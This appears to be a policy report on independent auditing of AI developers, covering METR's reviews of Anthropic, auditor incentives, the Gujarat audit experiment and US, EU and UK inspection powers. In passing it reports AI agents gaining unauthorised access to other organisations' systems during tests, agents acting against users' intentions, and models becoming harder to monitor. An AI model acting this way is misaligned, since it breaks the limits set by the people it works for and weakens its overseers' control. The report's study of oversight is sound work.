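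Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone who read only the public version could have agreed with its conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much, and monitoring will matter more as models become more capable.

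Anthropic could have vetoed this review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change during the company's checks. But Anthropic had chosen which examples went into the internal report, so the reviewers may have missed worse ones.

Sharing evidence can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

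METR has also criticised companies it hopes to work with again. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* responded to an earlier report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR said the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In October, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. One case cannot prove that criticism carries no penalty, but the fear of losing access may be exaggerated.

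METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the companies supplied their most capable internal models and that METR documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions. A joint study gives each company some reason to take part, since a refusal would be noticeable, and it makes the evaluator less dependent on any one of them.

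### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leading AI companies offered outside assessors a more permanent role. Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI named its own embedded assessors in November.

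An evaluator inside the company can follow up a surprising result the same day, and may notice documents they would not have known to request. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their findings without a veto from Anthropic. This is an improvement on the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

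However, Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, and it soon used this right extensively in another study. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR reported that it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competing developers. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

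These redactions matter more than usual because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A reader can reasonably accept a trusted evaluator's summary of clear evidence, but other experts need to see evidence that could be read in different ways, and the redactions prevent this.

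The same access did allow METR to dispute one of Anthropic's judgements in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outside experts have set conditions for such placements that go beyond office space and system access. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter deals partly with payment and ownership. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing. They would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when new problems emerge. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence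 the conclusions.

A cooling-off period is especially relevant to embedded evaluators, who may spend months working beside people they later want to work for. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, adds that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also help with redaction, because if METR cannot publish its evidence, a second evaluator with the same access could at least try to reach the same result.

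None of the placements gives the evaluator a right to stay. A regulator that relied on them could lose its source of information whenever a company ended an agreement, which a company would be most tempted to do when the findings were worst.

### The risk that evaluators leak secrets

Developers object that every outsider with access gives thieves another target, and METR's experience lends this some support. METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August that someone had stolen one of its API keys in March. A researcher had left the key on a personal cloud machine, in an app whose login check had failed. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often produce heavy traffic and because nobody had to pay a bill.

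The theft cost money but exposed no secrets, because the key worked only for publicly available models and the researcher who lost it had no access to confidential data. A second flaw, in METR's public website for viewing transcripts, was potentially more serious because it could have exposed unpublished data, including outputs from private models that METR had put in the wrong database. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. In May, attackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to advanced models, but METR found no evidence that they had obtained any of this data.

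Ottenheimer cites both incidents in his criticism of METR. The incidents are good reasons to control how evaluators hold sensitive material. A key can have a spending limit and expire after a few days, and outputs from private models can stay on separate systems. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, moved its public websites away from its internal systems and hired a head of security.

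For the deepest levels of access, the evaluator can work on the developer's premises, as the investigators did at OpenAI, so that the weights and raw transcripts never leave, but the developer may then be able to watch the evaluator's work. Secure hardware could protect both sides' secrets, which is the idea behind a recent double-blind pilot.

The security objection also depends on the assumption that secrets and models are safe while only the developer has them. But Forlini reports that OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

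## Who chooses, pays and regulates the auditor

An auditor with full access to a system may still hold back criticism if the audited company can switch to another auditor. Suppose the benefits vendor hires an audit firm, gives it the weights, the logs and as many interviews as it wants, and pays it $200,000 a year. The firm finds that the June change to the prompt almost doubled wrongful referrals. If it reports this plainly, the vendor can hire someone else next year, and other vendors may avoid a firm known for harsh reports. Knowing this, the firm may soften its report without being asked.

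### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the audited company can no longer choose and pay its auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's water and air, and sends the readings to the state pollution board.

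The scheme already had safeguards. The board recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

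The researchers and the board took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
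4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched these re-checks.

The researchers scored each auditor by taking the difference between its reading and the re-check for each pollutant, dividing it by the standard deviation of the re-checks, and averaging the results. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

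Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal standard, often by a narrow margin. The new rules cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully about the plants that could not dismiss them.

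Every plant in the test group received all the changes, so the experiment cannot establish which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor. The pollution board adopted random assignment in its regular scheme in 2015.

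### What carries over to AI

The comparison within audit firms is the most useful result for AI because it suggests that false reports came largely from how plants hired auditors, not from a few dishonest firms. Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour because the board could act on them by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity.

Re-measurement is much harder to copy. A chemist can take another sample from the same pipe and compare the two numbers. Similarly, a second examiner can repeat the auditor's test of the benefits model on 600 fresh honest claims. If the true rate of wrongful referrals were the reported 2%, the chance of finding 25 or more would be under one in 1,000, so that result would cast serious doubt on the audit.

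No such number exists for a finding that a general-purpose model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two competent evaluators can disagree about such a finding, as METR and Anthropic did over an early warning threshold, without either being lenient.

Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical alternative, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI oversight body could have a hidden flaw trained into a copy of a model and see whether the auditor reports it. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking four teams to investigate a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Only the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. If auditors cannot tell planted flaws from real ones, this would test their honesty as well as their skill, but the developer would have to help plant the flaws.

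Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms can examine the most capable AI models, a developer can build friendly relationships with all three. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

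Freedman and Hadfield (2026) are more optimistic. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, they argue that evaluators such as METR, cybersecurity companies and the big accounting firms already have much of the expertise, and that a legal requirement would create a market for it. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach. The shortage is probably real for the most capable models, since AI companies can outbid auditors for the same people. It is less serious for hiring or benefits algorithms, where a good statistician can do much of the auditing.

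The Gujarat auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluators who work inside a company for months. Lilian Edwards, a technology law scholar quoted by Krywko, calls that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An evaluator the company can't dismiss may still grow fond of its staff. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, though each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

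### Ways to choose and pay an auditor

The simplest arrangement is for the company to choose and pay its own auditor, as companies do in financial accounting. It needs no new institution, and a company can start at once. Credit ratings provide some evidence of the conflict of interest this creates. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies had more business at stake.

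Another option is for the company to pay for the audit while someone else chooses the auditor. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has suggested that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Local government in England does roughly this, with a central body that appoints auditors for nearly all councils and sets the fees the councils pay. This protects the auditors' independence, but it has not guaranteed that audits happen. Only five of 467 local bodies had a completed audit by the September 2023 deadline, partly because too few firms wanted the work. An AI scheme with low fees and few qualified firms could fail in the same way.

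Brundage has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding. Each developer would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and an independent body would use the money to hire auditors, so no single developer could punish an auditor by withholding payment. Developers might still share an interest in lenient audits, so they should not control the body that awards the contracts. The Gujarat study did not test this kind of levy, because its central fund used money raised for the research.

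Public auditors get their money from the legislature rather than from the company whose system they audit. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by government bodies and found that six failed its basic requirements. The agencies it audits cannot replace it. Public auditors have trouble recruiting because few governments pay what AI companies do. They may also be less independent when the system belongs to the government that sets their budget.

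Insurers could also choose auditors. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that Brundage expects some insurers to demand audits before they cover AI companies or their customers. An insurer that must pay for failures has good reason to want an accurate report. This incentive works best for ordinary losses, because a catastrophe could cost more than the insurer owns, and it would then pay for only part of the damage.

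Brundage's own organisation shows how difficult it is to avoid the industry's support completely. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that develops standards for AI audits. MINT Research reports that AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. According to Kahn, its early donors included foundations, an AI insurance company, and current and former non-executive employees of AI companies.

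Like the free credits in the benefits case, these credits create some dependence on the donors. Taking them from six companies only partly reduces that dependence, because credits from Google do not pay for tests of OpenAI's models. AVERI is mainly a think tank, so it could probably manage without the credits, unlike an evaluator that tests models all year. A pooled fund could buy the same access at the normal price, or a law could require developers to provide it and forbid them from cutting it off.

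### Licensing auditors

In the US, companies pay their own financial auditors, but the auditors of listed companies are under public supervision. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about half of it for work other than auditing. Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may audit listed companies, sets standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy.

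Companies still pay their auditors, but the Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. The rules also make it awkward to dismiss an auditor. A listed company that does so must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements, and the auditor must state publicly whether it agrees with the company's statement. AI companies could adopt this disclosure rule without waiting for a new institution. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also called for compulsory rotation of audit firms, which Congress left out of the Act.

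This system has a mixed record. The board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The public knows about these failures only because someone inspects the auditors. Gujarat's auditors also needed a licence, but many filed false readings until someone re-checked their work and the plants stopped choosing their own auditors.

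Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, proposed a comparable board for AI. As Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes it, the board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits. A national database of incidents would help decide which systems to examine first, and a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission would arrange access to company data. Raji's auditors would often represent people whom the system affects. They would have no contract with the company, so it could not dismiss them, but they would need another source of funding.

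Raji acknowledged in 2021 that the field had no agreed standard for a thorough audit. Krywko reported in September 2026 that it still had none. Until such a standard exists, a licensing board can check an auditor's finances and qualifications but will struggle to prove that a particular audit was poor.

### Audit rules in force and proposed

Four sets of US rules, not all of them enacted, require or promise outside audits of AI. Under all four, the audited company chooses the auditor or can use one that its supplier chose.

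| Rule | Who selects | Who pays | Who may dismiss | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law, enforced since July 2023 | Employer or software vendor | Whoever commissions the audit | Whoever commissions the audit | Summary of results |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| White House accord, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Company | Company | Company | No publication duty announced |
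| FRONTIER Act, pending in Congress | Developer, from a licensed pool for the main assessments | Developer | Developer, though the government can revoke a licence | Summary and redacted report |

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

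Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers for a 2024 study. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The others may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only where the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied on complaints and received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected 75% of them. Complaints are a poor way to find violations because rejected applicants rarely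 know that software was involved.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual audits of developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York require no independent audit.

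The developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts but do not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the next year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls. Much of the auditor's work is therefore checking whether the developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

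Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions but must explain them. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy too. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the Act's revenue threshold. The Act also charges large developers a share of the state's administrative costs. Illinois could have collected money for a common fund to pay auditors in the same way, but it left each developer to pay its own auditor.

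The White House accord has an earlier deadline and no legal force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

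In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord could be more useful if the board committees, rather than managers, had the power to hire and dismiss the auditors, as at listed companies.

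The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would add licensing for verifiers. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit on terms close to those in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. This organization would judge both whether the developer followed its own rules and whether its safeguards were adequate.

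Several provisions would reduce the developer's influence over the verifier. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. Officials could obtain the unredacted report and overrule excessive redactions in the public version. They could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This is the closest any of these rules comes to Gujarat's re-checks, though the extra assessments would not be random. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

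The bill would require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years, while a strict one could lose its client at the next renewal. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. That may persuade more firms to enter the market, but it also gives verifiers less reason to be careful.

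The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry criticized an earlier draft for its "aggressive auditing regime". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

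## Legal powers to compel inspection

A company can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator, and US audit rules let it choose its own auditor. A regulator with legal powers can demand evidence and fine a company that refuses to provide it. The European Commission has some of the widest powers of this kind. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 against any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

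### How a case proceeds under the EU AI Act

The Act calls the company that supplies a model its "provider". A case against a provider can have up to five steps, which the European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out:

1. The Commission requests information under Article 91. It can ask for the technical documents that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
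2. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional, and can come before an information request, a demand for access or a request for measures.
3. The AI Office evaluates the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. The Commission can require access to the model and appoint outside experts to do the work.
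4. The Commission requests measures under Article 93. It can tell the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. The Commission fines the provider under Article 101.

The AI Office needs one of two grounds for an evaluation. It can check whether a provider is complying, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, without requesting information first. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal alert.

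The structured dialogue helps a regulator that doesn't yet know which records exist, but it also reveals the regulator's suspicions to the provider. If, during a dialogue about measures, the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by offering to change their behaviour.

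The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Refusing access carries the same maximum as breaking the Act's main rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but the official text contains no such limit. A lower fine for refusal could make it cheaper to hide evidence of a serious breach than to hand it over. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no daily rate, so a provider that refuses for a year may not pay much more than one that refuses for a month.

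In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before finishing these steps if a breach seems likely on first examination. These measures may include keeping a model off the market.

### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), and the access it covers may include:

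- the API;
- internal access, up to every level that the provider gives its own employees;
- source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand the weights just to check a user manual. Each decision must specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't comply by offering an API too slow for the evaluation. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

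On paper, this is more than METR and Redwood Research received in the Hugging Face inquiry, when they could not run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI could refuse them without penalty, but refusing the Commission could lead to a fine if the Act covers the model.

The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's tests, as far as is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This power was in both the draft and the adopted text.

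If the Commission tests a model through the provider's API and the provider can keep the questions, the provider could train its next model on them. It could also work out from the questions what the Commission suspects and prepare its defence before the evaluation is over.

But the Commission couldn't be sure that a provider had obeyed an order to stop logging. Officials could inspect the hosting infrastructure, but they would need to know every place where the provider might keep a record. Switching off logs would also weaken security. METR took weeks to notice that someone had stolen one of its API keys, and a thief with the Commission's credentials would be even harder to detect if nobody recorded how those credentials were used. The Commission would therefore have to keep its own logs, which it would also need as evidence if the provider challenged the findings in court.

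The Commission can choose outside experts from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through public procurement. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months with AI providers, including competitors of the one being inspected. The provider can object to an expert, but its objection ends the appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

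### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the developers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor use after release and how much access they give outside evaluators. From the answers to the last question, the Commission may learn which parts of a system companies keep from evaluators. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

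On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

By mid-October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. The Commission sent further questions in November. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also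 asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet used its power to demand access to a model in these cases. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

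The companies' replies are still their own accounts of what happened, but the Commission can fine them for false or misleading answers, which METR and Redwood could not do. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European policy organisations urge the Commission to go further and evaluate the models. They argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about test results and computing use.

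It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Stanciuc reports that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts have questioned this. If the exemption applies, the Commission could demand employee-level access to the models OpenAI sells but not to the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

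### When national authorities may see source code

The powers described so far cover general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities will supervise most systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. The benefits model would probably be classed as high-risk.

These authorities can require documentation and the data sets used to train and test a system. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, they can see its source code only if they make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

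In the benefits case, the authority would first read the vendor's documents and test the system on old claims. If the tests showed too many wrongful referrals and the documents did not explain them, it could ask for the code. This order protects trade secrets but gives the vendor time. The authority must also keep what it learns confidential. The provision doesn't mention weights, although the rules for general-purpose models do. This is a serious gap for machine-learning systems, because their code reveals little without the weights.

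In *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to delete the source-code provision. *Section 3*, an online guide to the Act's enforcement rules, still lists source code among the things authorities can demand "in some cases".

The EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk AI systems through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Until these dates, an authority has no high-risk requirements to check, so it can't meet the first condition for seeing the code. Systems already on the market are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, except that those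 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

EU product-safety law also lets national authorities obtain samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, a power that could be more useful for independent oversight. The AI Act allows them to do this remotely (Future of Life Institute edition). An authority could therefore open an account under another name and test a hiring tool without the vendor knowing who was testing it.

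If the benefits vendor built its product on another company's general-purpose model, the national authority might need information from that company too. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, which predates the amendments, an authority that cannot get this information can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant, so the authority depends on its judgement. This procedure covers suppliers that an ordinary audit clause may miss.

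### Ofcom's power to watch tests

The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, but its Online Safety Act of 2023 gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, strong powers over social networks and search services. Ofcom has said these services include some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share what they generate.

Ofcom can require a company to let officials watch remotely, in real time, as it runs a test or as its algorithms operate. It must give at least seven days' notice before using either power. A live demonstration is better evidence than a written description because officials can see how the system responds and ask for another test. But the company's engineers still run the test and know what it is about, and the company could use the notice period to prepare a clean demonstration. The Commission, by contrast, can at least ask to run its own tests with logging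 turned off.

Ofcom has some powers that the AI Act does not give the Commission over general-purpose models. It can summon employees for interviews and inspect premises in the UK. It can also require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom Ofcom may choose and the company must pay. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and managers can face prosecution if a company withholds information.

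These penalties have less effect on a company with no staff or property in the UK. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its information requests. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay, and the company had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court.

### EU data access and the cases against X

The EU's Digital Services Act gives both officials and researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who study risks to society can request publicly visible data, and since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply for internal data.

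To get internal data, a researcher applies to a national regulator and must show independence from commercial interests, disclose funding and explain how they will protect the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. The platform can dispute the terms of access, but it has no say in who the researchers are. Because the platform still extracts the data itself, researchers need a way to check that nothing is missing.

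The Commission has enforced the simpler right, access to public data, against the social network X. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered misleading verification badges and a poor advertising archive. X has challenged the decision in court.

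The Commission had opened that case in December 2023 and took almost two years to reach a decision. A similar delay would be a serious problem in AI oversight, because a developer may replace a model several times in that period. Christoph still sees value in the early cases under the Digital Services Act, because companies took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating major platforms.

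In January 2025, as part of its wider investigation of X, the Commission also demanded that the company provide internal documents about its recommendation system, preserve records about future changes to that system, and give access to some of its commercial APIs. A similar preservation order would help in AI cases, since companies often replace models and delete old logs.

French prosecutors have gone further by using criminal law. They began investigating X in January 2025, after complaints that it had manipulated its recommendation algorithm. In July, X said the prosecutors had asked for the algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and that it had refused. It called the investigation politically motivated. X also objected to the experts it believed the prosecutors would use, one of whom had helped run a campaign urging people to leave the platform. The Commission's rules on experts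 allow this kind of objection, but the Commission can continue its own investigations while it considers one.

In February 2026, after widening the investigation to X's chatbot, Grok, the prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris. Unlike a request, a search doesn't let the company choose which documents to hand over, but it covers only what the company keeps in the country or can reach from there. A recommendation system that runs on American servers is much harder to seize than computers in a Paris office.

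### The United States

California's main law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and report on new models before releasing them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models used internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

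*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step, and says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

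SB 53 gives officials only weak means of verifying what companies tell them. It grants no specific right to run a model, see its weights or send in an expert. Officials can compare a company's reports with its published framework, but a company won't report an incident it has overlooked. The law's whistleblower protections partly make up for this, since employees can tell the attorney general about a danger without the company's approval.

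Federal agencies can already compel companies to produce documents. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit their effects on children. Such orders produce written answers and records rather than access to the model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to supply code, training data, weights and details of the training on request, and could not deploy a model without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

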